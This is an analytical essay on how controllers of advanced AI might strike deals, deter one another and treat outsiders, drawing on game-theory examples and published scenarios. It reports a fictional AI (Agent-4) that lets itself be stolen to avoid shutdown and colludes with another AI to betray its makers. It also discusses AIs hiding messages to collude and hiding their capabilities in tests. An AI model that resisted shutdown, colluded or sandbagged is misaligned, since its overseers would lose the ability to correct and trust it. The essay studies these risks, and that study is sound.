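Steven Veld (2026) imagines such a settlement in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional account of 2027 and the years after. In this scenario, two American competitors are only a month behind the leader, whereas in the project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, one American company leads the race.

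The leading company's system, Agent-4, has goals that conflict with those of its makers. It expects them to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The main Chinese system, Deep-1, also has its own goals and secretly allies with Agent-4, which helps it become the more capable Deep-2. Agent-4 then spreads copies of itself to other governments, and more than a dozen start using it. By December 2027, the two systems control large parts of several countries' weapons and have helped terrorists prepare dangerous viruses. Elara-3, a system that is mostly loyal to its American developer, opposes them and has access to far more computing power.

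The three agree that Deep-2 will get half of space, Agent-4 will get a quarter, and Elara-3 will manage the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about Earth and leave it to Elara-3. All three help design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce a public arms control treaty and the secret division of space.

Both sides have reasons to agree. In November, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and they expect to fall behind as Elara-3 uses its extra computing power to improve. Elara-3 wants to avoid deaths in a war and, like the people it represents, would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything. The two rebel systems mind risk less, so they can demand more than their strength would justify. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and China's government trusts it.

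Under Forethought's formula, a side with logarithmic utility that accepts a quarter of everything must believe its chance of winning is at most about 85%. The story describes a victory for the United States and Elara-3 only as probable. If their chance were 90%, they should have insisted on about 40%, unless avoiding deaths was worth the difference to them. The terms are therefore possible but generous, and they illustrate a disadvantage of caution, which is that the side that fears war most tends to give up more to avoid it.

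Veld also shows how the reason for keeping a promise can change between the two stages of a conflict. At first Agent-4 and Deep-2 stay loyal because neither can seize power alone. Once they and Elara-3 have agreed to share space, this is no longer enough to secure the agreement, because Elara-3 might become strong enough to defeat the others, or the others might find a decisive weapon. They need an enforcer, but it can control AI development only if it runs on most of the world's AI chips, and making new chips that run nothing else takes nearly a year.

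In the meantime, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. They cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips to make training impossible, and post foreign inspectors at the data centres. Intelligence agencies search for hidden computers, hoping to keep them below 5% of the total, while the United States watches for biological weapons. The economy suffers badly. Later, tamper-resistant devices let inspectors check what the computers are doing, and by the end of 2028 Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips. Governments then replace the ban on AI progress with a speed limit. The AI systems are fairly certain that they have built the division of space into Consensus-1's goals.

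The scenario is useful mainly because it makes these steps explicit, but it is not evidence that a deal would hold. Veld is unsure whether the treaty would be more likely to last or to collapse into a world war, and chose the version in which it lasts largely because it was easier to work out. Veld also took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, after running into problems with one ending that left it out and another in which it served many nations. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks events in the story move a bit too fast and turn out a bit too well. He suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or that a third world war might have broken out. He still takes the story seriously because similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises.

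The weakest part of the plan is the long wait for Consensus-1. In the earlier calculation, B needed a 72% chance that the enforcer would arrive in time. In the scenario, shutting down data centres allows time for this by stopping the balance of power from shifting. A freeze can therefore be worthwhile as a step towards a better arrangement, even if it would be unattractive as a permanent one.

### One joint AI or two lasting systems

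Consensus-1 enforces a division but lets each party do what it likes with its own part. Forethought sees advantages in a future with at least two separate systems, because a single ruler could impose narrow values on everyone and nobody would have anywhere else to go. People could compare separate systems, and the systems could compete peacefully or practise *moral trade*, in which each gives way on what matters more to the other. On this view, someone unsure which values are right should prefer such a future to one that depends on a single set of values.

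In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Forethought and finm's forum post summarising the paper, OscarD objected that two systems that last into the age of space settlement might threaten or fight each other, or waste resources racing to grab them. OscarD, who also wrote *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, would rather have the United States and China jointly build one superintelligence that decides how to use everything and gives some weight to each country's values. One mind should find it easier to trade off two sets of values than two rival minds would. This would also take care of enforcement, since the powers might have to build a joint AI to enforce any other agreement.

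In OscarD's more ambitious version, the governments would agree only on basic moral principles or a process of moral reflection, and the AI would work out the rest. Each government presumably believes that a fair process would prove it right, so both might accept. Suppose each is 80% confident that the joint AI will adopt its values. Even if their utility is linear, meaning they don't mind risk, each then values the joint AI at 8,000 units, compared with 5,000 from an equal split.

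The gain exists only because the two governments disagree about what the AI will conclude, and at least one of them is overconfident. They will start to find out which one while training the system. If early versions lean towards liberal democracy, China's expected 8,000 units could quickly fall to 2,000, giving it a reason to abandon or sabotage the project. A fixed split avoids this problem because both sides know from the start what they will get. The two governments would need to give up the ability to withdraw before they learned which way the AI was leaning, and that would be hard for governments that have trouble agreeing even on safety rules.

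Another reader, Will Aldred, added that a united humanity would be in a stronger position if it ever met another civilisation. Another, Michael Dickens, thought that if the two countries were willing to cooperate this closely, they should first agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do so safely. His objection also applies to two separate systems, because all of these settlements assume that somebody knows how to build an AI that does what its makers intended.

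The two proposals are closer than they first appear. In *freeing thucydides*, a deal also ends with a *singleton*, one body that holds all the world's military power. But it could control the weapons and leave culture and the spread of ideas alone, if the parties wanted that. One enforcer could then protect two or more different societies. This would avoid much of the danger of war that worries OscarD while keeping the variety that Forethought values, provided the enforcer interpreted its task narrowly.

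### How permanent a settlement could be

Earlier empires and alliances ended because their rulers died, their members quarrelled or outside rivals defeated them. An AI that held all the weapons would face none of these dangers, so according to the essay it could stay in control indefinitely. One actor that outgrew all the others could establish the same kind of lasting rule without any agreement.

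A settlement could begin with small agreements. The author expects these to lead quickly to larger ones, because parties that have found acceptable terms would rather give up their weapons for good than leave the balance open to challenge. This is convincing for controllers that fear losing, but less so for one that expects to grow stronger, since the calculation above shows that a leader can gain by waiting. Such a controller might sign the small agreements and delay the final one, unless the others gave it something in return for signing early.

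A permanent settlement would also lock in any mistakes it contained. Forethought worries that people may make enormous commitments before they are wise enough, and suggests agreements that a later, more capable AI could cancel if it found that the parties had seriously misjudged the terms when they signed. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the paper, goes further and suggests that the parties agree only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser successors to apply them fairly. But with vaguer terms, the outcome would depend more on who those successors are and what they want.

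The powers could instead agree for a limited time, perhaps only on resources that will be useful within 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how valuable the continent would turn out to be, and that provision may have made the treaty possible. But a time limit weakens the insurance. If one power's chance of winning has risen to 99% by the time the agreement expires, it will demand at least 91% of whatever remains. Both powers can foresee this, so they may spend the last years of the agreement racing for a better position, and the agreement could collapse early.

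*freeing thucydides* stresses that it is a separate question whether permanent peace among the controllers would be good. The settlement would serve whoever held power at the time. If AI systems are loyal to individual leaders instead of to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could take everything from everyone else and make the result permanent. AI systems with their own goals could do the same to all humans. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such systems could respect one another's property without respecting ours, and would strongly prefer to. They might inspect one another's minds or jointly oversee the building of a third AI, and humans would have no part in either arrangement. In Veld's story, China's government signs the public treaty without knowing about the secret one, and eventually loses power after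 the AI systems it trusted betray it.

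## Whether peace among the controllers would also protect outsiders

The peace among the AI systems in Veld's story does not protect the Chinese government they betray. The economist Robin Hanson argues that such a betrayal is harder than it looks, because the strong cannot rob the weak without damaging the rules that keep the strong safe from each other.

### Why the strong might leave the weak alone

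Hanson wrote *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* to answer readers who feared that robots would exterminate humans. He quotes his 1994 essay, in which he asked why short people don't kill all the tall people tonight. They might win if they acted together, but blond people could be the victims next week, and nobody knows where the killing would end. Most people could also agree to rob retirees, who no longer work, yet they don't.

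He gives two reasons. Organising a robbery on this scale is expensive, so it is only worthwhile if the victims own enough to cover the cost. The first robbery also makes the next one easier to organise, so everyone who takes part has more reason to fear becoming a victim.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this fear has to be. Three controllers each own 18% of the world and outsiders own the other 46%. If the controllers took everything the outsiders have and split it equally, each would own 33%. But the theft might lead to a second round, in which two controllers rob the third and leave it with 1%. Each is equally likely to be the victim. Controllers who value resources logarithmically would leave the outsiders alone only if they put the chance of a second round above 68%. If the outsiders owned just 4%, a chance of about 5% would be enough.

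The deterrent Hanson describes therefore protects poor outsiders better than rich ones. It also works only on controllers who dislike risk. A controller indifferent to risk would on average gain as much as it lost in the second round, so the prospect of that round would not deter it unless the fighting destroyed a great deal.

Law adds a further obstacle. It works because a very large group has committed in advance to side with whoever is attacked. Anyone who wants to turn that group against a minority must first win over a majority in secret, and everyone they approach might report them. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting the plot, the risk of exposure rises from about 2% for a plotter who needs two allies to over 99% for one who needs 500.

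None of this requires kindness, so it could restrain AI systems as well as people, but it does depend on how many controllers there are. Thousands of controllers of similar strength might go on upholding the law for everybody, including people with no power, because they would find it hard to organise anything else, whereas three could agree to stop in one conversation.

A clear line between the victims and everyone else puts the victims in more danger. Plotters have less persuading to do, because each person can guess which side the others will take. The robbery also looks like a special case, with no obvious next victim. The line between those who control powerful AI and those who don't may be very clear. In the earlier example with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three smaller members can expel the largest and still be safe from one another, so they needn't fear that one expulsion will lead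 to another.

Hanson agrees that separation is dangerous, noting that violence is more common between groups that geography or culture keeps apart. A well-integrated group hears about a plot early, can retaliate or propose a different victim, and has friends among the plotters. He therefore wants artificial minds to work, borrow and trade through the same institutions as humans, and he warns against treating them as property. Outsiders could follow the same advice by owning shares in the controllers' companies and using the same courts, instead of keeping to a separate economy.

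One reader replied that genocide has not been rare in the past 200 years. Many of its victims lived among their killers, which counts against the idea that integration protects people. The retirees are also a weak test, since they are other people's parents and most workers expect to retire one day. A better test would be how societies treat people the majority dislikes, such as criminals and hated minorities. Such people often fare badly, though perhaps not as badly as they would without law.

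### How enemies can agree at the expense of the weak

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (Thane Ruthenis, 2023) argues against another hope, that the controllers will distrust each other too much to combine. The reasoning behind this hope is that if several AI systems have goals that conflict with ours, their goals probably conflict with one another too, so humans might play them off against each other. Ruthenis responds that oligarchs who hate and fear each other still exploit the same population, because the powerful can negotiate with each other faster and more precisely than they can with the weak.

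In Ruthenis's story, two industrial nations arrive in the territory of a tribe that knows where the resources are. The nations hate each other, so a clever member of the tribe offers to help one of them trap the other in return for protection. The nation considers this sensible offer, but it meets its enemy many times before it next meets the tribe. It hints at the tribe's offer to win a point in another negotiation, the enemy becomes suspicious, and the trap loses value. Eventually the enemy makes a better offer, and the two nations agree to cheat the tribe.

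The tribe's offer may even leave the tribe worse off. Suppose the first nation would gain 10 from the trap and the second would lose 30. Once the second nation finds out, it can pay the first 15 to drop the plan, which leaves both better off than the trap would. The tribe has then increased what one enemy pays the other and received nothing.

Superintelligent systems might negotiate far more efficiently than the two nations. Ruthenis suggests that they could hide messages in ordinary text, or work out what the others would agree to without exchanging messages. They could also build a successor that pursued a mixture of their goals. Humans who could not check its goals could not be a party to the deal.

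A reader with software experience replied that engineers don't have to give AI systems the chance to plot. A system could check a patient's treatment, forget it, and assess a building a few milliseconds later, without knowing who had asked or whether anyone was watching. This would make collusion much harder for AI systems that people still control, but it would not restrain a human controller or an AI that had already become one.

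Governments may also be able to talk to weaker governments more easily than Ruthenis's nations can talk to the tribe. Another reader noted that leaders of developing countries sometimes study abroad and may have joined international networks, but doubted that this would fully remove their disadvantage. That disadvantage could grow if controllers let their AI systems negotiate and outsiders have no comparable systems.

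### Whether outsiders could split the controllers

The strongest reply to Ruthenis came from a reader who expected some AI systems to be partly aligned with humanity. Those systems would naturally share a cause and form a coalition that included humans. The systems that cared nothing for humans would form a second coalition only out of necessity, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. The reader also disputed the colonial analogy, arguing that rival colonisers mostly fought each other. Ruthenis conceded that the post had not addressed the best version of the opposing argument, but asked how often colonised peoples had gained by playing both sides.

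A controller might also side with the outsiders out of self-interest. In the opening example, each controller starts with 18 units and expects to have 30 after a settlement, and the coalition needs all three controllers. The outsiders could offer one controller 13 units to change sides. That controller would then have 31 units, and the outsiders would keep 33 instead of nothing.

But the shares also measure strength, and after the transfer the other two controllers together hold 36, more than the outsiders. The new ally must therefore fight for the outsiders rather than stay neutral. The commitment problem also returns, because the ally could take the 13 units and rejoin its old partners, giving the three of them 67 against the outsiders' 33. The outsiders would do better to hand over the units in instalments, so that their ally always had something to lose by deserting them, or to find a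 controller that cared what happened to them.

### Trade as a substitute for trust

A different approach is to make outsiders worth more as trading partners than as victims. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop this idea for humans and moderately powerful AI, which might defeat humanity but would run a real risk in trying. They treat each side as one player. For humans, attacking means switching the AI off, retraining it or controlling it completely. Each cell of the table lists the humans' payoff first and the AI's second.

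| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein think that threatening the AI with legal penalties would achieve little, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be switched off would not help much either, because the AI could not rely on humans to keep honouring it. A contract not to attack would also fail, because the victim of an attack would have no court left to sue in. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in return for a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can.

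Each side gains 3 from every such trade in the model. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, which is more than it could get from a successful attack. Peace then becomes a stable outcome, but not the only one, because a side that expects the other to attack should still attack first. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights early, before AI becomes dangerous, would show that humans intend to cooperate.

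The calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein expect impatience only to increase the number of trades required, but this holds only if the discount from one trade to the next is below 0.06%. At a discount of 0.1%, all future trades together are worth 3,000, so no number of them can outweigh the 5,000 prize for attacking. With thousands of trades a day, the discount would easily be small enough. A more serious problem is that the model keeps the prize at 5,000 however rich the two sides become, whereas a real attacker could also seize what trade had produced.

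Trade must also remain worthwhile when AI can do everything better than people. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still gains by paying an accountant $300, because her half-hour is worth $500. For the same reason, an AI with more valuable work to do might hire people to look after its servers. This argument from *comparative advantage* can fail. If the AI is short of energy, for example, and humans use energy to stay alive, the AI may gain more by taking the energy than by hiring them.

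Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence. According to Salib and Goldstein, Hindus and Muslims have less conflict in Indian cities where they have long traded, and Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade. But both groups in those Indian cities depended on human labour. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would not protect humans from an AI that could win with trivial losses or that needed nothing from them.

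### When the strong stop needing the weak

The transition from full dependence to none is long. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) works out how much exchange protects humans during that transition. In biology, *mutualism* is a relationship that benefits both partners. Here it means that humans and AI both do better than they would without each other, with life before AI as the baseline for humans.

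Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get enough to keep their labour and institutions going, the AI is fully productive. Otherwise it produces only a fraction θ of that output, so θ measures how independent it is of humans. An AI that cares nothing for humans will give up at most 1 − θ of the resources for their help. If humans could also destroy a fraction γ of its potential output when bargaining fails, that maximum rises to 1 − θ + γ.

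Suppose AI has made resources four times as productive when humans use them, so that humans need 25% of them to live as well as before and 20% to keep working.

| Output the AI can produce without humans (θ) | Output humans could destroy (γ) | Most the AI would leave to humans | Can humans be better off than before AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 40% | Yes |
| 80% | 0 | 20% | No |
| 80% | 10% | 30% | Yes |
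| 80% | 1% | 21% | No |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | No |

This is Mohseni's first theorem. The AI's capability does not matter in itself, because a more capable AI produces more with or without humans. But greater capability can still reduce the damage humans can do relative to what the AI produces. If the AI becomes ten times as productive while the damage humans can do stays the same, γ falls from 10% to 1%.

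A "yes" in the table means only that a good deal exists. The second theorem concerns the deal the two sides actually reach. Bargaining guarantees humans at least what they would have if no deal were reached, which may be less than they had before AI. In the first row, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer just the 20% that keeps humans working. By Mohseni's formula for human welfare, humans would then be about 13% worse off than before AI, even though the AI gained a great deal from their help.

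Competition can raise or lower the share that humans receive. If several AI systems bid for human help, they may raise that share as far as 1 − θ, or 40% in the first row. If several identical groups of humans offer the same help, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. Suppliers who bargain jointly avoid this undercutting because the AI cannot turn to anyone else, so workers in different countries would gain by acting together. Controllers would gain by agreeing not to bid against each other, and peace among them could make that agreement easier to reach. This could leave outsiders poorer even if no one attacked them.

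Whoever controls the scarce supply has the leverage. Mohseni computes an example in which a small elite controls the chips and other inputs that AI depends on. Even if the AI doesn't care about the elite, they stay better off than they were before AI until the AI needs almost nothing from anyone. Everyone else starts to depend on the AI caring about them much earlier.

Once an AI needs nothing from humans and has no reason to fear them, only its concern for them can protect them. Suppose it can produce 10 units of whatever it wants from the full stock of resources. In Mohseni's units, it will leave humans their 25% only if it puts a weight of at least 80% on human welfare and the rest on its own output. If it can produce 100 units, the weight must be nearly 98%. The required weight stops rising if resources become more productive for humans as fast as they do for the AI, or if the AI eventually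 has enough.

That concern must also survive competition between AI systems. A system that leaves 20% of its resources to humans grows more slowly than one that keeps everything, unless the selfish one is punished. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take 60% of their resources, selfish systems lose 30% on average, which is more than the generous systems give up, so the generous systems grow faster. But if the monitors come from the same population, the generous systems keep this advantage only while selfish systems make up less than a third of it.

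Mohseni answers several objections. One is that people will be cheap to keep in a very rich world. That may be true, but an indifferent AI would still have no reason to pay. American farmers and hauliers could have afforded to keep their horses and mules after buying tractors and lorries, but most of the animals disappeared. Another objection is that an AI with no use for people might leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that people would then lose nothing, but points out that the AI could make them poorer without attacking, by outbidding them for land and energy.

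Hanson expects humans to live comfortably on income from what they own, as long as everyone accepts the same law. Mohseni replies that somebody must enforce this law after humans have lost their leverage. If the enforcer is another AI, the outcome depends on whether that AI cares about humans.

Most of this carries over to human controllers. If AI remains an obedient tool, the stronger party in the model is whoever directs it, and the question becomes how much that person or government cares about everyone else. Human controllers may well care more than an AI would, and they may also be easier to satisfy. The theorems show what follows if the strong stop needing the weak, but Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that this will happen as AI improves.

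### What outsiders could still withhold

Some outsiders have more to bargain with than their labour. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which help supply or support American AI but are unlikely to build the best systems themselves. The United States needs them in its race with China. Davidson wants them to trade chips, chipmaking equipment and data centre sites for guaranteed access to the best models, and to be willing to supply China instead if the United States refuses.

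The threat works only if the United States and China are racing. If they settled with each other, neither would need to outbid the other for chips, and each might agree not to help the other's discontented allies. Some readers disliked the plan for other reasons. One thought that playing both sides would make a dangerous period chaotic, and another thought the countries making the threat should press for a ban on building AGI instead.

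Outsiders can use supply as leverage only until the controllers can replace it. Davidson therefore suggests that allies demand *kill switches*, which would let them destroy American data centres if the United States cut off their access to AI. Salib and Goldstein propose a similar mechanism against AI systems. It would cripple production of the most advanced chips after an attack on humanity, but most ordinary computing would continue. Such threats raise γ in Mohseni's model, but a controller would have good reason to build data centres where nobody else could reach them.

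Nuclear weapons offer the same kind of protection to the few outsiders who have them. Davidson advises middle powers to keep a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. This could deter an invasion but would be a poor way to demand a share of the controllers' wealth, because carrying out the threat would probably be suicidal.

Votes have force only while officials and soldiers respect election results, and automated forces could remove that condition. Taxes have also given citizens power over rulers. Mohseni cites research finding that governments are less accountable when they depend little on their citizens' taxes, as some oil states do. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI could end up in the same position. Workers could still strike during the transition, but each group would have to worry that the controllers would replace it with other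 workers or machines.

Outsiders should therefore use their leverage before it runs out. As a fallback, Davidson proposes that they insist the United States design its superintelligence to refuse to crush other countries. In Forethought's version, such an AI could still help the American economy outgrow all others, but it would never attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States would give up an option it may not want and keep its allies' cooperation.

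The difficulty is making the refusal permanent. The United States would have to be unable to retrain the AI, replace it or bomb the data centres it runs on, which means giving the AI permanent military and political power. Davidson compares checking this to predicting who would win a civil war. The outsiders might also fail to act in time. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities in tests, whether or not it is aligned with them.

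### How outsiders fare when the contest ends

Outsiders would have their best chance to trade their help for concessions if the controllers went to war with each other, but they would also be least likely to survive. Each side might want their factories, territory or soldiers and promise a great deal in return. But the winner would have no more reason to keep these promises than the controllers had to keep their promises to one another. Fighting with nuclear or biological weapons could also kill people who had taken no side.

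*One survivor* would have no partner to fear, so Hanson's slippery slope would not restrain it, and no rival could offer outsiders better terms. Outsiders would have to rely on the survivor's goodwill, whatever it still needed from them, and any damage they could still do. A survivor that cared about people could treat them very well, and it would not have to spend anything on an arms race.

An *armed balance* leaves outsiders with more than one possible customer. Controllers who compete for chips or military bases may pay outsiders well for them, and a weaker controller may protect outsiders because it might need them as allies later. But the controllers' arms spending would take resources that could have gone to everyone else, and outsiders would live with a constant risk of war. Outsiders would also lose bargaining power as each controller learned to manage without them.

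Under a *settlement*, outsiders' protection depends mostly on the terms. In the earlier example, the three controllers divide 90 units and take 30 each. Leaving outsiders 5% of the total would take only 1.5 units from each controller, so controllers who cared even slightly about outsiders might agree to it. Controllers who didn't care about outsiders or need their help would concede 5% only if outsiders could destroy at least that much. An enforcer AI that protected only the controllers would leave outsiders worse off, because the controllers could then rob them without fearing one another.

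The same enforcer could protect outsiders if the controllers included them in the agreement from the start. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes one such proposal, Daniel Kokotajlo's Plan A. Under it, the United States and China would verify each other's compliance with a slowdown of roughly a decade, develop AI in the open and spread it widely. Outsiders would gain AI of their own while the controllers still had reasons to bargain with them.

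## Whether one controller can pull ahead before the others react

Plan A depends on a treaty, but some strategists think rivals could restrain one another without one, because a controller that tries to pull far ahead gives all the others a reason to stop it. If the others can detect and interrupt the attempt, nobody gains a decisive advantage, and the contest becomes an armed balance. Otherwise, one controller may outgrow the rest and dictate terms to them.

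### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this kind of restraint *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival nearing dominance through AI will sabotage the rival's project, because a superintelligence would endanger everyone if the rival lost control of it and would give the rival power over everyone else if it kept control. Each state expects this sabotage and so does not try for dominance.

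The sabotage can escalate in steps. Spies find out where the project runs and who works on it. Hackers or blackmailed insiders then secretly spoil the training so that the finished model performs poorly. If that isn't enough, the state can openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, bomb the data centre, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think bombing will probably be unnecessary.

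*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the leading powers' situation, because attacking an AI project is much easier than protecting one. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

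States would have to maintain this balance. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other and neither was tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. They also want each state to make clear how it would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and admit inspectors who can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. They hope the standoff would give states time and a motive to develop such inspections, though they do not expect it to last for decades.

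The same powers would work together to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. They would be threatening one another while jointly deciding who else may have powerful AI. The controllers could therefore shut outsiders out without ever having reached a settlement with one another.

History gives some reason to doubt that states would carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries built nuclear arsenals.

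Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent, because a developer who doesn't know about it has no reason to stop. Training runs often go wrong by accident, which helps hide sabotage but might also lead a developer to blame a rival for an ordinary failure. Three controllers who each watch the other two could raise six different false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one is more than a quarter.

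### Growing in step

Forethought describes a related arrangement, in which the powers agree to grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations before they become large ones. This *balanced growth* can be self-enforcing if each power can see what the others have, no single violation can be decisive, and all of them care enough about the future.

In a simple example, two controllers divide 10 units a month. While both keep to the agreed pace, each gets 5. A controller that secretly speeds up gets 8 a month until the other notices. After that, they sabotage each other's projects forever, and each gets 3 a month. Both value a unit next month at 0.9 of a unit now.

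Keeping the agreement is worth 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 and so on, or 50. If the other side notices after one month, cheating is worth 8 + 0.9 × 30 = 35, so neither cheats. In general, cooperation lasts if the value of a unit next month, compared with one now, is at least

(gain from cheating − gain from cooperating) ÷ (gain from cheating − gain after retaliation).

Here that is (8 − 5) ÷ (8 − 3) = 0.6, so there is room to spare.

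Poor visibility can eliminate this margin, because cheating is worth more the longer it stays hidden. If it stays hidden for four months, it is worth about 47, still less than 50. At five months, it is worth slightly more than 50, and the agreement fails even though both controllers are as patient as before.

The danger of a decisive violation is harder to overcome. Suppose the other side always notices cheating after a month, but by then the cheater may have gained a decisive advantage, worth all 10 units a month from then on. Cheating is worthwhile if the chance of this is above about 24%. More patience barely helps, because a patient controller also cares more about permanent victory. If a unit next month is worth 0.99 of a unit now, the threshold rises only to 28%. Controllers who dislike risk would need a higher chance of success to cheat.

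Forethought suggests that the powers could each leave the others a way to disable its systems, as MAIM requires, so that a power would need a much larger lead to gain by cheating. It also worries that a power could build the decisive technology in secret.

### How one controller could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sketches a scenario in which the first project to build AGI uses it to develop superintelligence quickly, automate over 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much the project still needs from others. A private company would find this hardest, because its own government could notice and take control.

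Other countries could threaten war, or withhold equipment for making chips, until the leader shared its model. Both tactics would work less well against a group of governments that controlled the whole chip supply chain. Outsiders could therefore find it hard to stop such a group from excluding them, but its members could still depend on one another afterwards. If one member makes the best chips and another makes the machines that produce them, neither can pull ahead for long without first replacing what the other supplies.

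Differences in growth rates compound quickly. Suppose three controllers start level, and one doubles its resources every six months while the other two double theirs every year. After one year the fastest has as much as the other two together, and after two years it has twice as much. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) put Anthropic's revenue growth in the first half of 2026 at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold. Such rates cannot last long, and revenue is only one of the things a controller needs, but they show how unevenly leading developers can grow.

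Whether the others could react in time depends on both how fast the leader grows and how fast they act. Suppose a lead takes twelve months to become decisive, and a rival needs three months to notice it, two to decide what to do and two to prepare an attack. The rival has five months to spare. If the leader's progress doubles in speed, the lead becomes decisive after six months and the attack comes a month too late. By then the leader could also have copied the model to other data centres, and an attacker would have to find them all.

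The earlier a rival attacks a leader's project, the less it knows about that project. Suppose the rival would lose 30 units if the leader became dominant. It could lose 6 units by launching a strike that has an 80% chance of preventing this. The strike is worthwhile only if the project has at least a 25% chance of becoming decisive. The leader could respond by running a series of projects with a 20% chance each. None of them alone would justify an attack, but after four, the chance that at least one had succeeded would be 59%. To deter this, the rival would have to threaten to attack over a project that looked fairly safe.

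### The trap in racing for dominance

Advocates of an American race to superintelligence assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept both assumptions and argue that racing would defeat its own purpose. A rival that understood the danger would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. It might hack the project or strike it with conventional weapons, hoping the United States would not respond with nuclear ones.

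Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk. The first is that rivals don't realise how important superintelligence is, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The second is that the project stays secret, which they think unlikely because it would require huge data centres. The third is that rivals expect to win the race themselves, but then the race would be so close that nobody could risk slowing down for safety. Spying doesn't solve the problem, because if rivals can steal the model, the leader loses its lead, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

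Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would probably require a sudden leap in AI ability, because rivals would have time to copy or attack a project whose lead grew slowly. Developers would also be most likely to lose control of the AI during such a leap. If they kept control, the few people in charge could use the same advantage against their own country.

The paper therefore models the situation as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. If both hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too, so inspections could be far from perfect and still work.

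This conclusion depends heavily on racing alone being worth 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident in the other's restraint before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, no amount of confidence would be enough, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Controllers who had just taken everything from the outsiders might well value total victory more highly than the cautious states in this model do.

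A state can also race because it fears that someone else will. In the paper's example, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers losing control as bad as China building superintelligence, it races. Inspections that lowered its estimate for China below 10% would change the decision.

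Hendrycks and colleagues expect a treaty to fail unless it is backed by force, while Katzke and Futerman think the fear of war might be enough to make states comply with one. Both arguments depend on rivals noticing a dangerous project. Katzke and Futerman concede that such a project would be harder to notice if developers could spread training across many sites or if better algorithms let them use fewer chips.

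### How fast the leading developers are moving

The most detailed evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough guess that the use of AI in research explains about 80% of the speed-up.

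A rival would have missed this acceleration if it had counted data centres from space, and would have missed part of it if it had watched only Anthropic's products. The evidence included three unreleased models trained between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

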